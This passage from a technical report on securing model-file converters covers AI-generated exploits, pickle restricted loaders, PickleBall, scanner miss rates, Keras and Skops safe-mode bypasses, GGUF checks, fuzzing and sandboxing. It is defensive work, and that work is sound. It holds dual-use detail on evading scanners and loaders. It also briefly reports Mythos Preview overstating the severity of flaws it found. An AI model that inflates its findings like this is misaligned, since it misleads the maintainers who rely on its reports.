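In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models this capable would be widely available within six to twelve months. By November, an AI system built on GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, had also produced 157 exploits on a slightly smaller version of ExploitGym. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports an average cost of $20.91 per flaw attempted, which works out to about $116 per working exploit. The same system cost about $53 per exploit with the older GLM-5.2, but produced fewer. An attacker who runs such a model on their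 own computers also avoids the risk that an AI company will notice and close their account.

### Criticism of the AI results

Most of these exploit tests start with a known flaw, and some turn off the target's defences. The main ExploitGym tests left out several standard protections. In an Anthropic test on Firefox, Mythos Preview turned known crashes into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that Anthropic had removed Firefox's sandbox. The results are good evidence about p for one layer but much weaker evidence about a chain of three.

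This criticism doesn't apply to every result. The V8 tests kept the engine's own sandbox on. Mythos Preview also found a second flaw to combine with a known Linux flaw, and used the two to take full control of the machine for less than $2,000. And a test without a sandbox is realistic for a converter that doesn't have one.

In April, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of "thousands" of serious flaws from 198 reviewed reports. By late May, outside firms had checked 1,900 of 23,019 possible flaws and confirmed 91% of those, though Help Net Security cautions that they were probably not a random sample. Mythos also tended to exaggerate severity. Of the eight flaws with CVE numbers that it had rated critical, only one kept that rating after review.

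Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It does not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws, because companies had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. Most model converters have had far less scrutiny than curl, so they probably have more flaws left to find.

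Pesoli and colleagues also argue that cheaper exploits do not increase attacks proportionally, because attackers choose the cheapest reliable method. Someone who can steal a password has little reason to pay for an exploit. An attacker who can get people to run a command with a malicious chat template may not bother exploiting a memory error in a GGUF reader.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same AI models. Anderson's paper on open and closed systems showed that, under certain assumptions, making bugs easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. But this is true only once both sides have adjusted. If a new tool makes every bug ten times easier to find, then by Anderson's equations, an attacker who gets it first will find bugs ten times as fast as before. To bring that rate back to its earlier level, the developers would have to test with the new tool for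 about 90% as many hours as they had already tested with the old one.

They also have to fix what they find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on its programme for securing important software, says the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by May. Verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. The Decoder reports that maintainers of open-source projects had been told of 530 of these vulnerabilities and had patched 75, taking two weeks per fix on average.

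AI may shorten the time an attacker needs to write an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what it was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI framework designed to analyse patches and write exploits for the flaws they fix. This is a particular problem for open-source converters, whose fixes are public before most users have installed them.

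So far, records of real attacks show a smaller change. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. The median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%.

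VulnCheck's researcher concluded that AI was helping defenders more than attackers for now. The 1.3% figure is limited evidence for this because it depends on who found each flaw, not who wrote the exploit. It would not include attacks in which a criminal used AI to exploit a flaw that a person had found.

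## Tests of restricted loading and malware scanning

Many models exist only as pickle files, so a converter often has to read a pickle file before it can write a safer format. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found that the pickle-only ones had more than 400 million downloads a month in total.

A restricted loader reads a model file but lets it call only functions on an approved list. A malware scanner examines the file and warns the user if it detects something dangerous. When Kellas and colleagues tested two of each on the same models, the restricted loaders stopped every malicious file but refused many harmless ones. The scanners passed nearly all the harmless files, but one missed 11% of the malicious files and the other missed 48%.

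### How a restricted loader works

An ordinary pickle loader takes a function's name from the file, imports the function and calls it. A restricted loader looks the name up in a fixed table instead and stops with an error if the name is missing.

PyTorch's restricted mode, an option called `weights_only`, loads a file only if every function and type the file names is in a table of allowed ones. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the table contains the library's own tensor and number types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few simple containers. The toy tensor `embedding` would load normally because its pickle names only a rebuilding function. If the file named the function that runs operating-system commands, loading would fail before any command ran.

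PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6, which *Weekly Project News* dates to 29 January 2025. The developer mikaylagawarecki explained the reasons to users in *BC-Breaking Change*, citing a ByteDance intern who had put malicious code into checkpoints to attack large training clusters.

The new default also stops some harmless files from loading. Checkpoints that contain a whole model object fail to load, as do many that contain NumPy arrays or custom tensor types. According to the error message, users can turn the restriction off or approve the blocked function by name, but should do either only for a file they trust.

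PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends turning off restricted loading for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object. This advice is awkward for converters because old checkpoints are the ones people most often need to convert. PyTorch's *Security Policy* says never to load an untrusted file without that restriction, so someone with an old checkpoint from a stranger would have to approve its functions one at a time.

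Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class that `weights_only` does not permit. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Library developers sometimes respond by turning the restriction off for everyone. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without choosing to. An operator can override such code by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which applies the restriction to every `torch.load` call. Flair's models would then fail to load, which may be acceptable for a service that does not need them.

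### Flaws in PyTorch's restricted mode

In April 2025, PyTorch published an advisory for CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a checkpoint run code even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw affected every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery but does not explain how the attack works.

PyTorch 2.6 had already fixed the flaw about eleven weeks earlier, so users who relied on the new default were safe from it. The users at risk had followed the security advice and enabled the restriction manually in an older version. A conversion script that sets `weights_only=True` therefore still needs a recent version of PyTorch.

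Zhou also found the next flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which PyTorch disclosed in January 2026 and fixed in version 2.10.0. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two mistakes that could corrupt memory:

- Pickle has an instruction that stores a value under a key in a dictionary. The restricted loader also carried it out on objects that were not dictionaries.
- The loader did not make sure that the declared size of a tensor's data matched the amount of data in the file.

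The second mistake resembles the errors in GGUF readers. A PyTorch checkpoint is a ZIP archive that stores the pickle in one file and the numbers in others, so the pickle can specify more numbers than the archive contains.

A list of approved functions does not protect against this because the file does not have to call a function outside the list. The advisory says the flaw could lead to code execution but does not describe an attack that achieved this.

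The record for the 2026 flaw also lists the affected package as `pytorch`, but the package people install is called `torch`, the name used in the 2025 record. A tool that checked for vulnerable packages using only the 2026 record would probably miss an affected installation.

PyTorch's developers had warned of such problems three months before this disclosure, when they added a list of limitations to the documentation on 27 October 2025. According to PyTorch, restricted mode does not protect against files that crash or overload the program, and memory corruption may still be possible. A file can also load correctly and cause problems later. For example, it could supply a list of positions that other code uses to build a new tensor, and an invalid position could make that code write out of bounds.

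OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) covers another deserialization flaw, in the component of PyTorch 2.10.0 that loads `pt2` files. The record mentions a public exploit but does not connect the flaw with `weights_only`. The `weights_only` restriction belongs to one loading function and may not cover others in the same library.

The security policy for version 2.6 described `weights_only` as "secure to our knowledge" but noted that it had a much larger attack surface than safetensors. That ranking still seems right. The two flaws show that restricted mode can fail, but finding them took a specialist, whereas anyone can put a command in an ordinary pickle file.

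### How PickleBall makes a list for each library

PyTorch uses the same short allowlist for every model, so it rejects models from libraries that save objects of their own classes. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code. It does not need the model's training code, which is rarely public.

The user first chooses the class of model they expect to load. PickleBall then works through that class and everything it might contain:

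1. If a class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves the function that the method returns. It then looks at the types of that function's arguments.
2. If a class has no such method, PickleBall approves the class itself. It then looks at its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
3. It repeats this for each new class until none are left.

In an example from the paper, a class called `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall allows the class and then analyzes `Tensor`. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`, so PickleBall allows that function. The analysis ends there because the function's only argument is a filename, which is plain text. A file that named any other function would violate the policy.

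PickleBall keeps one list of names a file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. Keeping the lists separate limits the damage if the analysis approves too many classes, because most of them can only supply the structure of an object. The loader also prevents a file from renaming an imported function to match one it may call.

A simple loader would stop at the first name missing from its list of allowed names. PickleBall substitutes an empty object and continues, raising an error only if the program later tries to use that object. This helps with leftovers from training, such as optimizer settings, which many models contain but do not need to run.

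The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the checks added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading. The process was not fully automatic. The researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, usually because the analysis software could not read some newer Python features. They also used PyTorch's own approved list for PyTorch classes.

### How PickleBall performed

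The test used 336 models. The 252 harmless models each had at least 100 monthly downloads and came from 16 libraries. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners.

A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output for a test input as it did without restrictions. The researchers compared PickleBall with `weights_only` and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer. ModelScan inspects a file without running it, while ModelTracer, from the 2024 study by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, loads the file and monitors what happens.

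| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The overall rates for harmless models depend heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. PyTorch's restricted mode (`weights_only`) loaded every model from 12 libraries, so PickleBall offered no advantage there. Restricted mode loaded none from the other four, which were Flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four but failed to load two from the first 12.

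It loaded 17 of 18 Flair models but only 19 of 63 YOLO models. All 44 YOLO failures came from inconsistent names. For example, a policy might allow `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the model referred to the same class as `models.common.Conv`. Better handling of these names could probably allow many of these models to load, but a loader that treats two names as equal must ensure that both refer to the same code.

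PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models because their attacks relied on functions such as `eval`, which none of its lists included. This is strong evidence that it blocks the attacks people have used so far, but weaker evidence that it never fails, even against similar attacks. A loader that let through 3.5% of malicious files would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 84 randomly chosen ones in a row.

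### "Safe" modes that still ran code

Digregorio and colleagues looked for flaws in two loaders meant to restore a complete model securely from one file: Keras with its `safe_mode` option, and Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models. They excluded PyTorch's restricted mode because its users have to supply the model's code separately.

Both loaders read a model description in JSON, which contains no executable code. But the JSON names Python classes and functions that the loader has to turn into working objects. The researchers found six ways to make this step run an attacker's code, three in each loader.

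Keras's safe mode was designed to block one type of layer that can contain Python code. The researchers found that a model's settings could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Keras 3.9 fixed this by accepting only functions from a short list of trusted modules.

The researchers then bypassed the fix using functions from Keras itself, which was on the trusted list. One of those functions turned safe mode off. Keras's developers responded by making it check each object's type as well as where it came from, and by blocking several of Keras's own functions.

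The third flaw was easier to exploit. If a user set `safe_mode=True` and opened a model in the old HDF5 format, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability and told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. The Keras developers nevertheless fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

Before loading a file, Skops lists any types it does not already trust, and the user decides whether to approve them. In two of the flaws, Skops displayed and checked one name but chose which function to use based on another. A user could approve a harmless type, such as a whole number, and unknowingly allow other code to run. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws.

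The last flaw was in a feature that writes a description of a model. Skops files are ZIP archives, and if the feature was given a file that was not, it silently opened the file with a pickle-based loader. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to allow this explicitly.

The danger comes from rebuilding arbitrary objects, whichever format describes them, so these results do not mean that JSON is as dangerous as pickle. A safetensors header is also JSON, but it describes only tensors, so a program reading it never has to look up a function.

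### What users believed

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had experience loading or sharing models. They showed participants short programs with the protective options on and off, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one. They did not mention that the study was about security.

| Option | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
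|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Feeling safer with either option on was reasonable, since each blocks some attacks. But safe mode reassured people more than `weights_only` did, even though Google's security team has advised against relying on safe mode. The name "safe" may partly explain the difference. The question about `weights_only` also mentioned that users would need to get the model's code separately, which may have given people another concern.

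Of the 53 respondents, 39 would also feel more comfortable if the model came from a site such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts. The survey measured how respondents felt about a few lines of code, not what they do at work.

### How scanners work and why they miss files

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them. They collect the names of the functions the file would import and check them against a denylist of forbidden functions. Others, such as ModelTracer, load the file and watch for suspicious actions.

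A denylist is hard to complete because Python and its add-on packages contain a huge number of functions, some of which can start a program or call another function indirectly. If 200 functions on a computer could help an attacker and a scanner lists 190 of them, the attacker can use any of the other ten. A restricted loader that leaves ten harmless functions off its approved list will fail to load some models, but this doesn't help the attacker.

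An approved list may also include a function that turns out to be dangerous, but it is much easier to review. In the PickleBall test, no policy allowed a file to call more than 64 functions.

ModelScan missed nine malicious models in that test. Five used functions that were not on its denylist. Three fetched their harmful code in a later step, which the scanner could not detect by reading the first file. In the last, the scanner stopped reading at an early end marker, although an ordinary loader would have stopped there too.

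ModelTracer missed 40 models, largely because it did not count reading and writing files as suspicious. Harmless models also read and write files, so flagging these actions would have caused many false alarms.

False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. In the 2024 study by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, about one file in 930 was malicious. At that rate, 93,000 files would include about 100 malicious ones. With the accuracy it had in the PickleBall test, ModelScan would correctly flag about 89 of them and wrongly flag about 5,900 harmless files, so only about 1.5% of its warnings would be correct.

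This probably exaggerates the problem, since the test deliberately included libraries with unusual classes. But even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms at that rate. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marked imports in a popular Flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do.

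### A test of Hugging Face's scanners

Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded examples of their six attacks to Hugging Face, with the company's permission and without disguising the files. They also uploaded five other Keras models for comparison. Four were harmless, although two of those contained a layer that can hold Python code. The fifth had a malicious layer of the same type.

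| Scanner | Attacks flagged (of 6) | Harmless models flagged (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 0 | 0 |
| ClamAV | 0 | 0 |
| Protect AI | 3 | 2 |
| JFrog | 2 | 2 |

ClamAV's result is unsurprising because it is a general antivirus program. Picklescan seems to have chosen files to examine by extension. It ignored a malicious pickle file named as a Skops model but recognised the same file when the researchers renamed it with a common PyTorch extension.

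Protect AI and JFrog flagged both harmless models that had the suspect type of layer, even though the layers did nothing. JFrog also flagged the fifth comparison model, whose layer was malicious, but Protect AI did not.

Hugging Face gives each file the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. It labelled three of the attacks "Unsafe" and gave one no final label because JFrog's scan never finished. It labelled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe", although none of the four scanners supported that format. A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate, and a converter should not treat a "Safe" label as permission to load a file without restrictions.

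Eleven files are too few to estimate how often these scanners fail, and their developers may have improved them since. But the test shows that combining several scanners does not help if they all have the same gap.

### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all the malicious models in the PickleBall test had been found by an earlier search and came from attackers who had no reason to expect PickleBall. An attacker can install a scanner or restricted loader and keep changing a file until it gets through. Kellas and colleagues built two models to evade scanners, and these got past two leading ones. They also cite PickleCloak, another research group's tool that automatically searches for functions missing from scanners' denylists.

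Nobody has run an equally thorough test of this kind on PickleBall. An attacker could try to combine approved functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall or `weights_only` but leave the question open. The second Keras flaw is a reason for concern, because the researchers combined functions from a newly added list of trusted modules in this way. However, Keras's list covered whole modules, which gave them far more functions to work with than PickleBall's would.

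The tests also left out several kinds of attack that matter to converters. The PickleBall study did not cover files that exhaust a computer's memory, or weights altered to change a model's behaviour. Restricting pickle loading also has no effect on malicious chat templates or false sizes in GGUF files.

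## How to build a converter that withstands malicious files

Developers can't count on finding every flaw in a converter, so a hardened one has to reject most malicious files and also limit the damage when one succeeds. A good way to do both is to divide the work among four programs:

1. A fetcher downloads the model's files.
2. A worker reads them in a sandbox and writes the converted model.
3. A checker compares the new model with the original in a second sandbox.
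4. A publisher signs the result and uploads it. No other program has the upload token.

No one seems to have published a test of a complete converter built this way. Most of the rules for reading files come from past failures, tests support a few of the isolation measures, and the rest is engineering judgement.

### Fetching the files

The fetcher should request one exact revision of the model, because the Diffusers timing flaw let a model's owner change the settings between two downloads. It should also record the length and hash of each file and refuse any file above a set size.

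The fetcher can get the list of files from the hosting site, so it doesn't have to parse the model. It puts the files in a read-only folder with no links and gives the worker the list. If the model refers to another file, the worker looks up the name in the list and stops if the name isn't there. This blocks paths that lead out of the folder, since they are never on the list.

Past failures justify this rule. Besides the ONNX and HDF5 cases, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) reports three CVEs for unsafe paths in code that handles model files. The HDF5 library opens external files automatically, so the worker must also reject files that use external storage or virtual datasets before it reads any weights.

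### Reading the file

A file reader can be strict only if the format's specification is strict. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* sets out the current rules for safetensors, which forbid duplicate names in the header and gaps between tensors.

Other readers can still lack the reference library's checks. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files*, an individual's report, describes an independent C++ reader that did not check its size calculation for overflow. Dahlgren and colleagues had recommended publishing a set of test files so developers could confirm that different readers accept and reject the same ones. They had also suggested describing the format in Kaitai Struct, a language from which a tool can generate readers. Both recommendations are engineering judgement, but the C++ flaw is a good reason to follow them.

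A file reader with less code is easier to check. Hugging Face lists about 400 lines of code for safetensors and 210,000 for HDF5. It describes its comparison as probably biased, and the safetensors count is for an early version, but the difference is large enough to matter.

The reader also needs a limit on every count and length. *Vulnerability Report*, another individual's account, points out that a safetensors header can stay below the 100 MB limit and still list more than 100,000 tensors, which could slow or crash a server. *GGUF Nested Array (ARRAY-of-ARRAY) Uncontrolled Recursion* describes a 12 KB file of nested arrays that crashes llama.cpp's Python reader, so nesting needs a limit too.

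The exact limits are a matter of judgement. The limits proposed in the May 2026 post to oss-security were 64 MB for a GGUF string and 1,048,576 for the alignment, both far more than an ordinary model needs. Developers can also check these values in a large sample of real models and set each limit somewhat above the highest value they find.

Checked arithmetic, which reports an overflow instead of wrapping around, is among the defences best supported by past failures. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an unchecked total in llama.cpp that led to out-of-bounds reads and writes. The same errors can occur after a program has read the file. In 2026, the developers of ONNX Runtime, which runs ONNX models, replaced ordinary arithmetic in several operators with a type that checks each multiplication for overflow (*Use SafeInt for size arithmetic in CPU tensor operators to prevent overflow*).

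The following pseudocode checks one GGUF tensor entry. Division rounds down, and `data_length` is the actual number of bytes from the start of the data section to the end of the file. The number type determines how many weights share a block and how many bytes the block takes.

```
function check_tensor(entry, data_length, names_seen):
    require 1 <= length(entry.name) <= 64
    require entry.name not in names_seen
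    require 1 <= length(entry.dims) <= 4
    require entry.type in TYPE_TABLE

    block = TYPE_TABLE[entry.type]
    count = 1
    for d in entry.dims:
        require d >= 1
        require count <= MAX_WEIGHTS / d
        count = count * d

    require entry.dims[0] mod block.weights == 0
    blocks = count / block.weights
    require blocks <= data_length / block.bytes
    size = blocks * block.bytes

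    require entry.offset mod ALIGNMENT == 0
    require entry.offset <= data_length
    require size <= data_length - entry.offset
    return size
```

Before each multiplication, the code divides to check that the product cannot overflow. The last line of checks subtracts instead of adding because `entry.offset + size` could wrap around.

In the toy file, the data section is 48 bytes long without any final padding. The tensor `embedding` has four weights of 4 bytes each and starts at offset 32, so its 16 bytes fit exactly. If an attacker changes its shape to 2^32 by 2^32 and `MAX_WEIGHTS` is 2^40, the function stops at the second dimension, because 2^32 is greater than 2^40 ÷ 2^32, which is 256.

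Requiring each dimension to be at least 1 prevents division by zero but also excludes empty tensors. Some real models contain these, as the safetensors developers discovered, so a converter that needs to accept them should handle dimensions of zero separately.

After checking every entry, the worker sorts the tensors by offset. It confirms that they don't overlap, that only alignment padding separates them, and that the file ends after the last tensor. The last check would have caught the Windows program that Mir2k hid at the end of a GGUF file.

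The worker also needs a restricted loader for pickle files, because these rules don't make them safe to open. The worker should copy only the metadata fields it recognises, and treat a chat template as text that it never runs.

### Testing the reader

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered files to see which ones make it fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each file reaches. If changing one byte of the toy file makes the reader run its code for 16-bit numbers, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. Over millions of runs, it can get past checks that purely random files would almost never pass.

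A small out-of-bounds read often causes no visible failure, so testers combine the fuzzer with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and stops the program if it touches one. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches other errors, such as signed integer overflow. By default it ignores unsigned overflow, which C and C++ allow, but many of the GGUF size calculations used unsigned integers. To expose an overflow in one of these calculations, the fuzzer has to find a file in which the wrong size also causes a bad memory access.

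A property test uses a tool to generate inputs that might break a rule that should hold for every input. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote tests to check that safetensors reads back the same tensors it wrote. *safetensors 0.4.1* lists a property-testing tool among the library's development dependencies. A more useful property for security is that the code that reads a file must either reject it or return tensors that lie entirely inside it.

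llama.cpp receives continuous fuzzing from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, but this sounds more reassuring than it is. Fuzz Introspector (2026), a coverage report from 12 April, lists six fuzz targets, which are small programs that feed the fuzzer's data to part of llama.cpp. The target for loading models had run 56 functions, about 5% of those it could reach. It had run none of the code in `gguf.cpp`, the GGUF reader.

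Another target, which also tries to run the model, did reach the reader. That target covered about 23% of its reachable functions. None of the six targets reached the quantizer's core code, so being part of OSS-Fuzz is little evidence that llama.cpp's conversion tools are safe. Outsiders also can't easily count the bugs OSS-Fuzz has found because, according to Trail of Bits, only maintainers can see its bug reports at first.

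Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) got a better result from a more direct test in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*. They fuzzed GGUF loading for 24 hours with both detectors on and found no crash or memory error in more than 12 million runs. The reader also rejected every malformed file they made by hand, including ones with false dimensions and offsets.

This suggests that the reader now handles many simple errors well. It doesn't rule out another flaw like CVE-2026-33298, which needed three dimensions whose combined size wrapped round to a plausible number. A fuzzer that alters bytes without regard to the format is unlikely to find such a combination in a day. Format-aware fuzzers, which distinguish dimensions from names, can do better, and Crucible's *Specialized Harnesses* describes GGUF targets that have format-aware versions.

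ONNX was further behind. *Add OSS-Fuzz integration for ONNX* (Fehlner, 2026) proposed five fuzz targets in April and was still open in late May. An early version of one target passed data in a form the function could not accept, so it tested nothing until a developer corrected it. A later version had to work around a known crash from excessive recursion. All five targets supply the model from memory, so they would probably miss flaws in how ONNX opens external files.

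Safetensors had fuzzers when Trail of Bits audited it, but the auditors found an overflow. The fuzzers may have missed it because it caused a failure only when a program requested part of a tensor. According to *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, the independent C++ reader had a similar gap because its fuzzer tested only the old interface, leaving a new one unfuzzed for about seven months. AddressSanitizer confirmed an out-of-bounds read in the new interface.

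Converter developers should fuzz the whole process, from opening the file to writing the new one, and check which code the fuzzer reaches. 8kSec suggests using language models to write the fuzz targets, which removes much of the tedious work.

AI agents can also look for flaws that cause no memory error. Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, used them to search Rust projects and confirmed 63 findings by reproducing them, including crashes, very slow calculations and integer errors that reached unsafe code. By August, maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of them. These findings are good evidence that a converter written in Rust still needs testing.

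### Isolating the worker

The worker should run in a new sandbox for each model, and the operator should delete the sandbox afterwards. Otherwise, code in one model could change the next conversion, as HiddenLayer showed in a test application.

Using a new process for each file also keeps one user's data out of another's reach, because the process holds no earlier user's data to leak. Ibrahim and colleagues had 12 users send text to the same model server, one after another, then examined its memory and recovered text from 11 of them. When they changed the program to erase some of this data after use, the number of copies fell from 110 to 78, but they could still recover text from 11 users.

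The worker needs no network connection because the fetcher has already downloaded everything. It also needs no credentials, and the July 2026 intrusion and the 2024 demonstration both showed the danger of keeping them in the same place as a file reader. Without network access or credentials in the sandbox, an attacker who takes over the worker controls little more than the output for their own model, which they could have altered before submitting it.

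The operator can build the sandbox from several kinds of barrier:

| Barrier | What it stops | What an attacker may still use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Access to the host's files, processes and network, if the operator configures it well | A flaw in the host's kernel, which the container shares | Very little memory or time |
| System-call filter | Requests to the kernel that the converter doesn't need, such as starting another program | The requests it allows, including reading any file the worker can open | Little running cost, but a library update may need a new request and stop working |
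| Virtual machine | Direct access to the host's kernel, because the machine has its own | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine | More memory and a slower start, from under a second to a minute or so |

In Tokarev and Itach's attack on an Android sample app, the phone's security rules blocked the function for running system commands, but code running inside the app could still have read the app's private files and stolen its stored credentials. A filter around a converter would likewise leave the upload token exposed if the token were in the converter's sandbox.

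A private user can reasonably choose a container with no network. A public service should probably use a virtual machine with a container or filter inside it, because attackers can try repeatedly and AI models have already combined Linux kernel flaws to take over a machine. These recommendations are engineering judgement, since none of the tests compares these barriers on a converter. The added delay seems modest. A virtual machine that takes two seconds to start adds less than 2% to a two-minute conversion.

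The sandbox should normally have no access to a graphics processor. Most conversions can run without one, and a graphics driver would give an attacker more code to exploit. llama.cpp's security policy also warns that data may leak between models that share a graphics processor.

Past failures justify limiting the memory and time available to each conversion. In Ollama, for example, a tiny file could trigger a request for a terabyte of memory. The operator can calculate the memory limit from the size of the download. A worker that keeps both the old and new weights in memory might get twice the file's size plus 2 GB. If the worker exceeds its limit, only that conversion fails.

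### Checking and publishing the result

The worker should build the new file from the tensors it has validated instead of editing a copy of the old one. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, does this for GGUF files. It leaves the weights unchanged and removes data from four hiding places. Düzgün found two of these in real malware and the other two only in laboratory tests.

The checker has to treat this new file as hostile, because an attacker may have taken over the worker. It should accept only one simple output format and apply the same strict rules as before. It also needs its own sandbox without credentials.

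The checker then reads the original file, ideally with different code from the worker's, and compares its tensors with those in the converted file. If the conversion doesn't change the precision, every weight should match exactly. Running the same converter twice and comparing the results is a weaker check, because an exploit that worked once might produce the same false output again.

Quantized weights won't match exactly, but the checker can calculate how far apart they should be. For example, llama.cpp's 8-bit format divides weights into blocks of 32 and rounds each to one of 255 evenly spaced values. If the largest weight in a block is 1.27, the spacing is:

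1.27 ÷ 127 = 0.01

Each restored weight should then be within about 0.005 of the original, with a small allowance for rounding the spacing. A larger difference means something has gone wrong. Staying within the limit doesn't prove the model behaves identically, because many small errors can add up.

If the comparison succeeds, the checker gives the publisher the new file's hash. The publisher handles the file only as bytes, so a false tensor size or a malicious template cannot affect it. The publisher confirms that the hash matches, then signs and uploads the file. Its token should allow it to propose a change but not to accept one.

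The publisher signs a model by using a private key to compute a short code, the signature, from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The signature should also cover a record of the source revision, the hashes of the original files, and the converter's version and settings. If researchers later find a flaw in a version of the converter, the operator can use these records to find every model that version converted.

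A signature proves where a file came from, but it doesn't show that the file is harmless. Mir2k could have validly signed the models that contained a trojan. A careful conversion service could also sign a faithful copy of a model whose original chat template was malicious. Signing therefore helps most against impersonation and against changes made after publication, and it protects users only if they check the signature and have good reason to trust the signer.

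### Maintaining the converter

After fixing a flaw, developers should search for the same mistake elsewhere, because they have repeatedly failed to do so. For example, llama.cpp's 2025 fix missed a faulty calculation a few lines away. Developers can start by listing every place that uses the same field or the same unchecked operation. They should also keep the file that revealed the flaw, along with variations on it, as permanent tests.

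Sergei G notes that a security fix in an indirect dependency doesn't help users until every project in between has adopted it. A converter's operator should keep a list of the exact library versions in use and rebuild the worker when one of them gets a security fix.

Old conversion scripts may have nobody willing to maintain them. Removing them from the installed package, as Hugging Face did with some of its scripts, still leaves them in the source repository. Any script that stays there should at least refuse to load unrestricted pickles. If the maintainers can't make that change, deleting the script is safer than leaving it with a warning.

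### Who should carry the burden

llama.cpp's security policy, as Debian packaged it in early 2026, tells users always to run untrusted models in a sandbox. The project's maintainers are volunteers, and they ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Each report must include a working demonstration. They accept help from AI in preparing a report, but not reports written entirely by AI.

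The policy also lists the parts of the project in which the maintainers will treat a flaw as a vulnerability. These include the core code, the Python GGUF library and most of the web server. The list covers the quantizer's core code, but not its command-line program or the script that converts safetensors to GGUF. The maintainers want people to report problems in unlisted parts as ordinary public issues, so a flaw in the conversion script could become known before there is a fix.

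Earlier versions of the policy had no such list. ngxson (2026) proposed a change to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability", and the project adopted it on 11 January. Six days earlier, the maintainers had closed one of Cyera's reports without a fix, nearly six months after receiving it. Tokarev and Itach found the flaw still there in June. The flaw involves a number that the calling program supplies, so the maintainers could reasonably expect that program to check it, though Cyera could as reasonably reply that one check in llama.cpp would protect every program that uses it.

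The maintainers have good reason to limit the reports they accept, because someone has to spend time disproving exaggerated ones, such as several of the AI agent's findings in May 2026. Sergei G argues that maintainers should reject poor reports without refusing all AI-assisted ones, and the 33 resolved findings support this. llama.cpp's requirement for a working demonstration already filters out many bad reports, so its additional rule about AI authorship may exclude some good ones for little benefit.

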